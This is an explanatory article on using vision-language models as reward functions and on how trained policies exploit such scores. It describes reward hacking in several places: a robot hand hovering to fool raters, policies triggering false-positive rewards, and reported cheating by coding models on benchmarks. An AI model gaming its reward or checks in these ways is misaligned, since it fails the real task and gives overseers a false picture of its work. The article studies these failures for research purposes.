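# Vision-language models as reward functions: how trained systems exploit the score instead of doing the task

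## How a vision-language model's score becomes a reward

A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images and text together and can score, describe or answer questions about images. Researchers use VLMs to train other systems, such as robots, game-playing agents and image generators. A person describes what they want in a sentence, the system in training produces an image, a video or an answer, and the VLM returns a number for how well the two match. This number is called an alignment score (unrelated to the alignment of AI with human aims). Training uses the score as the reward and changes the system in whatever way raises it.

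Training on the score often makes the system better at the task. But the score is only a proxy for the task, and sometimes the system raises it through behaviour that fails at the intended task or harms it. This is usually called reward hacking.

### Reinforcement learning and the trouble with writing rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the system finds its environment in some state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is the policy, written $\pi$. One run through the environment, state by state and action by action, is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

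$$g = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The average return over the trajectories that a policy produces is the policy's value, $J(\pi)$, and the algorithm's whole job is to push $J(\pi)$ up. An image generator fits the same scheme in a simple form: a prompt goes in, a picture comes out, and one reward arrives at the end.

The algorithm has access only to the reward, not the task, so somebody has to write a reward that captures the task, which is harder than it looks. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face, and never stacked anything. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes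 a boat-racing game in which the score came from hitting targets along the course. The trained boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and rammed other boats, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race.

A designer can patch the Lego reward by also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face and that the two blocks line up, but the next task will need its own patches. Robotics labs often resort to fragile tricks, such as rewards that detect a placed object by tracking coloured pixels in one part of the camera image (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026, *From Demonstrations to Rewards*). People could instead watch the robot and rate it, but reinforcement learning needs a great many ratings, and paying people for them is expensive.

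Describing a task in a sentence is appealing because it can replace a hand-written reward function. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues specified one task for a simulated humanoid with the words "a humanoid robot kneeling" and used a VLM to provide the reward, so nobody had to work out which joint angles count as kneeling.

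### Cosine similarity between CLIP vectors

The VLM in that experiment was CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) in the same space. Radford and colleagues trained the encoders on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. In each training step, CLIP received a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ texts, and training moved the vectors of the $N$ true pairs closer together and those of the $N^2 - N$ false pairs farther apart. Their batch size of 32,768 gives about a billion pairings per step.

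"Together" and "apart" refer to the angle between vectors. The cosine of that angle is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For an instruction with text vector $t$ and a camera image with vector $v$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{t \cdot v}{\lVert t \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

CLIP was trained to tell captions apart, not to judge whether a task had been completed, and for most photographs the objects in view are probably enough to pick the right caption. As a toy example of what can follow, suppose the embedding space has only three coordinates, which measure how strongly an input suggests a red block, a blue block and one thing stacked on another. (Real CLIP vectors have far more coordinates, and none is labeled.) The instruction is "a red block on top of a blue block", and the text encoder gives the two objects more weight than the relation between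 them.

| Input | Red block | Blue block | Stacking | Cosine with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | 2 | 2 | 1 | |
| Red on blue, with the gripper hiding part of the blue block | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Blocks side by side, both in full view | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Red block leaning against the blue one, both in full view | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |

The stacked blocks score $(2 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2)/(3 \cdot 3) = 8/9$, or 0.89. The blocks lying side by side score $8/(3 \cdot 2.83)$, or 0.94, so the wrong image gets the higher reward. A policy that keeps searching can even get a perfect score by propping one block against the other, without doing the task. The weights here are invented, but the weakness is plausible. Rocamonde and colleagues list limited spatial reasoning among the known VLM limitations behind the failures they saw. They also tried goal-baseline regularisation,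 which removes some of the task-irrelevant information from the image vector.

### Asking a generative VLM

Other VLMs produce text, so the reward can come from their answer to a question. The crudest method is to ask a yes-or-no question at the end of each attempt and give a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no. The probabilities the model assigns to possible answers give a finer signal. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every candidate. VQAScore, introduced in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), puts a caption into a question, such as 'Does this figure show "The moon is over the cow"?', and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score. *DEPICT* (October 2026), a later scoring method, uses the same question for one of its terms.

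Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) do something similar for robot video in *TOPReward*. They give the model a video and a statement that it shows a robot completing a given task, then ask whether the statement is true. The reward at time $t$ is the logarithm of the probability of the token "True", given the video so far. The reward is about −0.69 for a probability of 0.5, about −0.11 for 0.9, and 0 for 1.

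Chen and colleagues compared their method, which uses the probability the VLM assigns to "True", with asking the VLM to write a percentage. On 497 recordings of robots succeeding at 113 real tasks, they checked whether later moments got higher scores, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect order. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, written percentages reached 0.316 and the probability of "True" reached 0.942. With Molmo2-8B the figures were about zero and 0.619. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a second dataset, percentages did better, at 0.572 against 0.430, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to the chat formatting that Google's interface imposes. So the advantage depends on the model. These comparisons also measure only how well a method orders moments in successful recordings, and a score that rose with time regardless of the instruction would do well too. Chen and colleagues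 therefore tested separately whether the reward depends on the instruction, and report that it does. Neither test included a policy searching for images that raise the score.

### Training a VLM on human preferences

A third source of scores is a VLM that developers have fine-tuned for the purpose. People look at pairs of images or videos and pick the better one, and the developers adjust the VLM until it gives the winners higher scores. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of the choice:

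$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If A leads by one point, people should prefer it about 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88 percent. The result is a reward model, a learned model whose output serves as the reward.

Developers can get a single score from a vision-language model in several ways. *SoliReward* (2025) lists a small added network that reads the model's last internal vector, special tokens that each carry one kind of score, and the probability that the model answers "yes". *RewardDance* (2025), from ByteDance, uses as its reward the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a new image is better than a reference image.

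Human preferences bring the score closer to what people like, which CLIP's captions were not meant to measure, but they do not make the score checkable. A program can often verify the final answer to a math problem, but no program can verify that a picture is good. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats image rewards as imperfect proxies for human preferences. All the scores above are proxy rewards, which are rewards used in training that stand in for the intended task. Ground truth is a measure of the task that does not depend on the proxy, such as the simulator's record of where the blocks are, or labels from people.

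### Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

Language model training also moved from human judges to AI judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a reward model trained on their choices supplies the reward. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human comparisons about harmfulness with those of an AI model guided by a short list of written principles. They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The term has since widened, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, applies it to AI models that produce either pairwise preferences or plain scores.

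RLAIF caught on because it is cheap and seems to work. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one summariser on AI preferences and another on human preferences. Human raters preferred the AI-trained model's summaries to those of a baseline trained on neither 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the human-trained model. When raters compared the two trained models directly, they split evenly. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. They also tried replacing the reward model with an off-the-shelf language model that rates each answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, then rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If the model puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the average is 7.5 before rescaling.

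The reward described in the previous pages works the same way, with a VLM judging an image instead of a language model judging an answer. Using CLIP scores or yes-probabilities as rewards is clearly RLAIF, because an AI model makes every judgement. A VLM fine-tuned on human preferences is a less clear case, because people made the original choices. But people do not look at the images that the policy makes during training, and Bai and colleagues point out that in RLHF, too, the reward comes from a model and not directly from human oversight.

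### Omissions, random errors and exploited errors

When a trained system gets a high score for the wrong behaviour, three different things may have happened, and they call for different remedies.

The instruction may leave out part of what the person wanted. *GARDO* (2025) gives an example from image generation, where training with a reward for legible text produced readable text in noisy, unrealistic images with blurry backgrounds. The scorer rated the text correctly, but the reward didn't cover the rest of the image, so a more accurate scorer would not have helped. Rocamonde and colleagues distinguish this problem from poor generalisation by the VLM. They expect poor generalisation to decrease as VLMs improve, but the risk of a misspecified reward to grow as tasks become too complex to describe in one sentence.

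The scorer may also make random errors, which do less damage than one might expect. Suppose a VLM gives the wrong yes-or-no answer one time in ten, regardless of what the image shows. A policy that succeeds with probability $p$ receives an average reward of $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$. This average rises with $p$, so a better policy still earns more, although the noise slows learning.

A real VLM's errors usually depend on the image. Similar images tend to draw the same wrong answer, so a policy can collect the same undeserved reward repeatedly. Suppose the VLM wrongly answers yes 60 percent of the time when a robot has merely lifted a part, and otherwise errs 10 percent of the time. A policy that only ever lifts the part earns 0.6 on average. A policy that attempts the whole job and succeeds 30 percent of the time earns $0.3 \cdot 0.9 + 0.7 \cdot 0.1 = 0.34$, so training will favour the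 policy that only lifts.

Gumbsch and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulated assembly task, in which a robot arm has to fit a nut in place. Their VLM often reported success too early, sometimes when the arm had only picked the nut up. This produced false positive rewards, meaning rewards for behaviour that did not fulfil the instruction. Over five training runs, the VLM's reward rose while true success stayed at zero. To fix this, they search for a better-worded instruction before training, testing each wording on a few demonstrations. The search gives the rate of correct rejections a hundred times the weight of the rate of correct acceptances. This weighting makes sense because a missed success removes some of the policy's training signal, whereas a policy can converge on behaviour that reliably triggers a false positive.

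Measuring the false positive rate on both a fixed collection of images and the trained policy's own output can distinguish random errors from exploited ones. If the errors are random, the two rates will be similar. A much higher rate on the policy's output means that training has steered the policy toward the errors. The second measurement is a ground-truth audit, a check of the trained policy or its high-scoring outputs against ground truth. Accuracy on the fixed collection cannot replace this audit. If the sentence describing the task omits a requirement, the auditor must also know what was wanted, because someone who has only that sentence will agree with the scorer.

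El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the harm from exploiting a measure's errors depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how large the rare errors get. Pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal in what they call the weak case and harmful in the strong case, which long tails make more likely. OpenAI warned in 2016 that reward functions built from neural networks might contain "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

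### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take a true reward with values $J_1$, a proxy with values $J_2$, and a set of possible policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

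A proxy is hackable if it scores some policy above another that has greater true value. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its score can never lower the true value.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than a set the owner prefers.

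But this safety disappears once the robot can randomise its actions. For example, one robot might clean only the attic, on six days out of ten, and another only the kitchen, every day. The first gets the higher proxy reward, 0.6 against 0, even though the second is worth more to the owner, 1 against 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may randomise their actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Trained policies normally randomise, so in practice any VLM score that departs at all from the intended ranking is hackable.

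A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, because the reversed pair may involve policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. They recommend limiting the available policies or limiting the optimisation. A KL penalty limits the optimisation by lowering the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. An ensemble of several reward models instead aims to reduce the proxy's errors.

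*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to practice. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and calls such a proxy hackable if the policy that scores highest on it earns less true reward than the base policy. This fits an image generator, which could already produce images before reinforcement learning, but it fits a robot starting from nothing less well, because a policy with no successes cannot get worse at succeeding, however much false reward it collects.

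### Goodhart's law in four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. The top-scoring picture out of a thousand is usually a worse match than its score suggests.
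- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Vivid colour goes with attractive pictures up to a point, and training on aesthetic rewards carries on past it, to the oversaturated colours and extreme contrast that *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, reports.
- Causal: proxy and goal are correlated, but changing the one does not change the other. Tidy rooms tend to appear in well-lit photographs, so a cleaning robot could raise its score by switching on a lamp.
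- Adversarial: an agent with a different goal works on the proxy. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball hovered between the ball and the camera, and the person rating the video took it for a grasp, as Krakovna and colleagues recount.

The variants often occur together, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. The hovering hand could count as causal, since it changed the view without changing the grip. Regressional error is always present because no proxy is exact, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) regards it as the easiest to correct for, since one can discount a high score in advance. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. It also causes most overoptimisation, which is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings a better result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set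 the adversarial variant aside because models at the time were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and warned that its findings might not hold once models could.

### How common it is now

Models have since become strong enough to hack their rewards. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey the field and find reward hacking under human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checkers. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects figures mostly from coding agents. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark, and the reviewing model judged that 63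 percent of the successful attempts had looked up a known solution. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Of the comparisons Rogero cites, two found that they generally do, each with one family of models as an exception, and another found the opposite.

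## CLIP as the reward for a simulated humanoid

Much of the later work extends the kneeling humanoid experiment or uses it as a baseline. Rocamonde and colleagues report that Mahmoudieh and colleagues had already trained on CLIP scores for robotic manipulation in 2022, but only after fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on a dataset they had built for that purpose. Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP as published and described each task in one sentence. Their humanoid is a jointed figure in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and most of the poses they wanted it to learn had no existing reward function.

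### The training loop

The reward at each time step is the cosine similarity between the sentence and the current camera image. Training goes as follows:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the sentence into a vector. The sentence never changes, so this happens once.
2. The policy acts in the simulator, and the program stores each step without a reward.
3. Once enough steps have piled up (3,200 for the humanoid), CLIP's image encoder turns the camera images into vectors. The program computes the cosines and attaches them to the steps as rewards.
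4. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience, uses the scored steps to update the policy, and the loop returns to step 2.

A humanoid training run lasted 10 million steps, divided into episodes of 100 steps. The humanoid earns a reward at every step, so its best strategy is to get into the highest-scoring pose it can reach and stay there.

Rocamonde and colleagues first tried the method on two classic control problems. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole, and the usual version ends the episode when the pole falls. They removed that rule because it lets any positive reward teach balancing, since longer episodes collect more reward. The CLIP reward solved CartPole without the rule. In MountainCar, a car has to reach the top of a hill. With the standard, very abstract graphics, the CLIP reward peaked in roughly the right place but was badly shaped elsewhere,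 and training failed. After they added textures to the car and the mountain and used the regularisation described next, training succeeded every time for most settings.

### Goal-baseline regularisation

A camera image contains details unrelated to the task, such as the floor and the sky, which move the image vector away from the vector for the goal sentence. Goal-baseline regularisation is meant to remove this effect by using a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot".

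Let $g$, $b$ and $s$ be the vectors for the goal, the baseline and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the straight line through $b$ and $g$. Moving along $L$ from $b$ to $g$ represents the change from a robot in general to a kneeling one. The reward is

$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(s) + (1-\alpha)\,s - g \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L(s)$ is the point on the line nearest to $s$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the image vector moves toward that point. With $\alpha = 0$ the projection drops out, and because $s$ and $g$ have length 1,

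$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s - g\rVert^2 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1 - 2\,s\cdot g) = s \cdot g,$$

which is the plain cosine similarity. With $\alpha = 1$ only the position along the line counts:

$$\mathrm{proj}_L(s) = b + \lambda\,(g-b), \qquad \lambda = \frac{(s-b)\cdot(g-b)}{\lVert g-b\rVert^2}.$$

Anything in the image at right angles to $g - b$ then has no effect on the reward.

In an invented example, three coordinates stand for a robot, kneeling, and a busy background. Let $b = (1, 0, 0)$ and $g = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$, so that $g - b = (-0.2, 0.6, 0)$.

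| Image | Vector | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling robot, busy background | (0.48, 0.36, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Standing robot, plain background | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Busy background, no robot | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Plain cosine similarity scores the standing robot higher than the kneeling one, because the background makes up most of the kneeling robot's vector. For the kneeling image, $\lambda$ is $0.32/0.4 = 0.8$, so its projection is $(0.84, 0.48, 0)$. This removes the background, so the kneeling robot ranks first. But full projection also ranks an empty scene above a standing robot. The goal vector has a slightly smaller robot coordinate than the baseline, so removing the robot counts as progress along the line. With $\alpha = 0.5$, all three images are in a sensible order.

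Rocamonde and colleagues likewise found that most intermediate values of $\alpha$ did better than 0 or 1, and they warn that the line may not capture everything relevant. The regularisation helped small CLIP models more than large ones. They did not use it for their main humanoid results.

### Five poses learned, three not

The researchers tried eight poses, using the first sentence they wrote to describe each one. One author then watched 100 episodes per pose and estimated how much of each episode the humanoid spent in the pose. An episode counted as a success if the humanoid spent at least half of it in the pose.

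| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Side splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |

These figures come from a scene that the researchers had adapted to CLIP. In the simulator's original scene, kneeling succeeded 36 percent of the time. More realistic colours for the humanoid and the background raised this to 91 percent, and a fixed camera angled slightly down at the figure raised it to 100. This is probably because CLIP learned from internet images, few of which look like MuJoCo's default graphics. The researchers therefore had to design the scene as part of designing the reward, and they needed human ratings to tell which scene worked.

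More work on the wording and the training settings brought no major improvement on the three failed tasks. Regularisation with $\alpha = 0.2$ made little difference, and higher values made things worse. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the humanoid's round feet make standing on one leg very hard or even impossible, and that CLIP cannot tell crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a blog post about the same experiments, adds that the humanoid could cross its arms or stand on one leg briefly.

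These success rates don't show whether the failures count as reward hacking. If CLIP scores ordinary standing higher than crossed arms, the policy learned the behaviour that earned more reward, and better training would only make it stand more reliably. If CLIP scores crossed arms higher, the reward was right but the policy failed to learn the pose. To find out which is true, one could place the humanoid in the correct pose by hand and compare its score with those of the policy's own images.

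### Scorer size and EPIC distance

Rocamonde and colleagues trained kneeling policies with four CLIP models, using two runs for each. The success rate was 0 percent with the three smaller models (RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14) and 100 percent with ViT-bigG-14, the largest CLIP model publicly available at the time. Yet EPIC distance, a second measure of the same four models, improved smoothly with size.

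Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC as a way to compare two reward functions without training a policy on either. Two functions can produce different numbers and still favour the same behaviour, for instance if one is always twice the other. EPIC first removes differences that cannot change which policy is best. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen collection of steps and converts it to a distance:

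$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exact opposites.

For a pose, the true reward is simply 1 if a person labels the image as showing the pose and 0 if not. If $p$ is the share of images that show it, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of all the CLIP scores, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the average CLIP scores with and without the pose, the correlation is

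$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

A low EPIC distance means that kneeling images score well above other images on average. But training pushes a policy toward the highest score it can reach, and an average is a poor guide to which images score highest.

In an invented example, a collection has 500 images of kneeling, 490 of standing and 10 of a half-crouch. Standing scores 0.20 and the half-crouch 0.30. If a CLIP model scores kneeling at 0.29, the EPIC distance is 0.11, and a well-trained policy will crouch and never kneel. If a slightly better model scores kneeling at 0.31, the distance only falls to 0.09, but kneeling is now the best pose available and success can go from 0 to 100 percent. Something like this could explain why success jumped while the EPIC distance fell smoothly. Rocamonde and colleagues say they could not predict from the smooth trend when training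 would start to work.

Their choice of images may have widened the gap. They took the images from checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) of the run that had earned the highest reward from the largest CLIP model, and an author labelled each one. The collection may therefore include few or no images of the wrong poses that policies reached with the smaller models, which are the images where a smaller model's errors matter most.

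Gleave and colleagues do prove a guarantee for EPIC, but it depends on this very point. If $\pi_A$ is the best policy for the true reward $R_A$, and $\pi_B$ is the best policy for the learned one, the true value lost by training on the learned reward is at most

$$J(\pi_A) - J(\pi_B) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D.$$

$K$ depends on how well the collection covers the steps the two policies take. It grows when they often visit situations that are rare in the collection, and if they visit situations the collection lacks, no finite $K$ exists and the guarantee does not apply. The bound is also loose. The humanoid experiments used a discount of 0.95, which makes $16/(1-\gamma)$ equal to 320, while a policy that knelt at every step forever would have a return of only 20. *STARC* (2023) adds the theoretical objection that EPIC does not bound the loss relative to the total available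 reward, which is usually what one wants to know.

A robot experiment in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same weakness in another measure of separation. The reward model distinguished successes from failures well on the starting policy's attempts, but training on it made the robot open the wrong drawer more often.

### Was the method "remarkably robust"?

Rocamonde and colleagues describe their method as "remarkably robust as long as the VLM is large enough". How they chose policies gives this some support. They saved a checkpoint every 128,000 steps, about 78 per run, and for each pose evaluated only the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across four runs. If any checkpoint had scored higher with a wrong pose, they would have picked it, but for five poses the checkpoint they picked did the task.

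But the same procedure leaves one policy per pose, so the 100 episodes behind each success rate are all attempts by a single policy. The success rate therefore measures how consistent that policy was, not how often training works. The table would look the same if the other three runs had settled on wrong poses with slightly lower scores.

The ratings are a smaller worry. Rocamonde and colleagues call their protocol "very basic" and possibly biased, and they published videos so others could judge. One rater's leniency could easily shift the 64 percent for hands on hips, but it is less likely to have turned 0 percent into 100 percent for kneeling.

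The larger gap is that the study did not test the effect of optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how long training pushes on the score. Detecting overoptimisation would have required human ratings at many points in a run, and rating was already too expensive for some of the comparisons the researchers wanted. Lindner and colleagues leave the question to future work and call it the first major open question about the method. They say they were somewhat surprised to find so little reward hacking. In preliminary experiments with smaller CLIP models, they had seen behaviour that looked like reward hacking, but it disappeared with larger models. They tested the effect of model size only on kneeling, though they expected other poses to behave similarly.

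"Robust" therefore overstates the result. The largest CLIP model continued to work as a reward through 10 million steps of training on five still poses, in a scene adapted to suit it, but it failed on three others.

### Checking CLIP rewards against ground truth

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) ran a similar experiment with a better check, using two simulated environments that record whether the agent has really done the task. In a virtual house, the agent had to find, lift or move objects, and on an emulated Android phone, it had to open apps. The agents trained only on a reward derived from CLIP, while the researchers logged the true reward.

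Their reward is a yes or a no instead of a raw cosine. For an image $s$ and a goal $g$, they compare the similarity with that of other goals $g'$ from the same environment:

$$p = \frac{e^{\,s\cdot g/\tau}}{\sum_{g'} e^{\,s\cdot g'/\tau}}.$$

The sum includes $g$ itself. The reward is 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and a reward of 1 ends the episode. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect $p$. With $\tau = 0.01$ and similarities of 0.30 for the goal and 0.28 and 0.25 for two alternatives, $p$ is 0.88. A background that raises every similarity equally cancels out, so the alternatives partly serve the purpose of a baseline sentence. But cosine similarity can still produce false positives, because an image can pass by resembling the goal more than it resembles the listed alternatives.

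True reward rose along with the CLIP reward in both environments, but a gap remained between them because of scoring errors. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking "within the training budget", by which they mean that true reward never fell while the CLIP reward kept rising. This is good evidence against overoptimisation at that length of training, but it does not rule out false positives, since a policy can collect some undeserved rewards while improving at the task.

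Larger CLIP models, from 200 million up to 1.4 billion parameters, were more accurate on a fixed set of recordings from the house, and agents trained on them also earned more true reward. There was no sudden jump like the one for kneeling. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. On the phone, "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]", probably because internet captions describe pictures and seldom contain commands.

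### Using the score only for pretraining

Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) were more pessimistic about such rewards in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*. They plotted the scores of three vision-language models over recordings of a robot arm doing tasks correctly. The scores were noisy and did not rise smoothly as the robot got closer to finishing. They judged that training directly on the scores was unlikely to give stable results, and used them only in a first phase of training, where mistakes do less harm.

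In that phase the robot practised on randomly generated scenes with many different instructions. The score came from R3M, a model trained on people's first-person videos, and measured progress since the first image of the episode. It made up only a tenth of the reward. The rest was a novelty bonus for reaching situations the robot could not yet predict. In a second phase the robot learned each task from a reward computed from the simulator's state.

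Robots pretrained this way learned new tasks faster than robots starting from scratch, and did at least as well as robots pretrained on novelty alone. The second phase limits the harm from a wrong score, because a habit that only raised the R3M score gets no reward there. But somebody has to write a reward function for every task, which the kneeling experiment did not require.

### Did larger models fix it?

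Rocamonde and colleagues expected more capable VLMs to overcome most of the limitations they found. Later tests suggest that some of these limitations came from CLIP and others from the method.

Abstract graphics are still a problem for CLIP. *ARM-FM* (2025) reports a test of the CLIP reward, with goal-baseline regularisation, in MiniGrid, a set of puzzles in which a red triangle moves around a grid to find keys and open doors. The agent made no progress on any task. This fits the MountainCar result. The goal sentences also described more than a pose, for instance that the agent had opened the door and reached the goal room.

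Any reward based on single images has trouble with motion. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *MVR* that a humanoid rewarded for looking like "running" in each image will keep returning to the one pose that matches best, whereas running means alternating between poses. Their method scores videos from four camera angles and combines this score with an ordinary task reward. It outperformed the single-image method across 19 tasks.

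A model that scores video must be able to follow what happens in it. In *ViSTa Dataset*, Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024) asked models to match more than 4,000 videos with step-by-step descriptions. CLIP, a video version of it called ViCLIP, and OpenAI's GPT-4o all recognised objects well. CLIP and ViCLIP did poorly at judging whether someone had carried out an action correctly, and even GPT-4o had trouble with complex actions such as heating food. Judging the order of actions was harder still. The researchers averaged CLIP's vectors over all the frames, so a video would get the same score if it were played backwards. All three models did worse on simulated scenes than on comparable real ones.

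*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of stronger models. It trained robots from scratch on 40 manipulation tasks, nearly all simulated, with a VLM's estimate of progress as the only reward. Robots trained with LIV, a CLIP-style model for robotics, had almost no success. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded but far more capable than CLIP, were better scorers. Still, robots trained on GPT-5's estimates reached 50 percent success on only 7 of the 40 tasks, and those trained on Gemini's did so on only 5.

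The failures were mostly reward hacking. Schroeder and colleagues compared the VLM's progress estimates with the true progress recorded in the simulator. In the typical failure for general-purpose models, the estimate was high but true progress was low. Common causes were events too brief for the model to detect, objects partly out of view, and credit for a gripper that was only near its target or lined up with it.

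Schroeder and colleagues also trained their own scorer, SOLE-R1, from an 8-billion-parameter model, using videos of robots making and undoing progress. It reached 50 percent success on 24 tasks, and where it failed, its reward was more often too flat or noisy to learn from than too generous. A version trained only on expert demonstrations produced more reward hacking, so examples of failure seem to matter more here than general ability. Neither this study nor the other later tests retested crossed arms or hands on hips, so we don't know whether a stronger scorer would have fixed those two poses.

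## A robot arm that matched the camera view without reaching its target

This kind of trick fooled human judges before it fooled VLMs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. A rater watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds.

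The hand that hovered in front of a ball came from this project. OpenAI's 2017 blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences*, includes a clip of the fake grasp. OpenAI responded by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

The training method allowed for human mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time. But the gripper mistake was not random, since the same pose would fool raters repeatedly. The researchers also told contractors who rated other simulated robots to judge only events they saw in the clip. That rule would not have helped either, because the raters saw what looked like a grasp.

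In *Investigating Reward Hacking When Using Vision-Language Models as Reward Models* (2025), a report for a Stanford course, the students Fronsdal, Sun and Quake tested whether a VLM reward model could be exploited in the same way. They used a single environment, where training took about 35 hours, and had time for only a few runs, so their numbers are rough. But the failure is unusually easy to explain.

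### CLIP compared with generative VLMs

The students first compared two kinds of scorer on simpler tasks. One was CLIP with goal-baseline regularisation. The other was a generative VLM, either Qwen2.5-VL 32B or Google's Gemma 3 27B, that took an image and output a number.

| Task | CLIP | Generative VLM |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | Solved, but took about three times as many training steps | Solved (Qwen), faster than with the standard reward |
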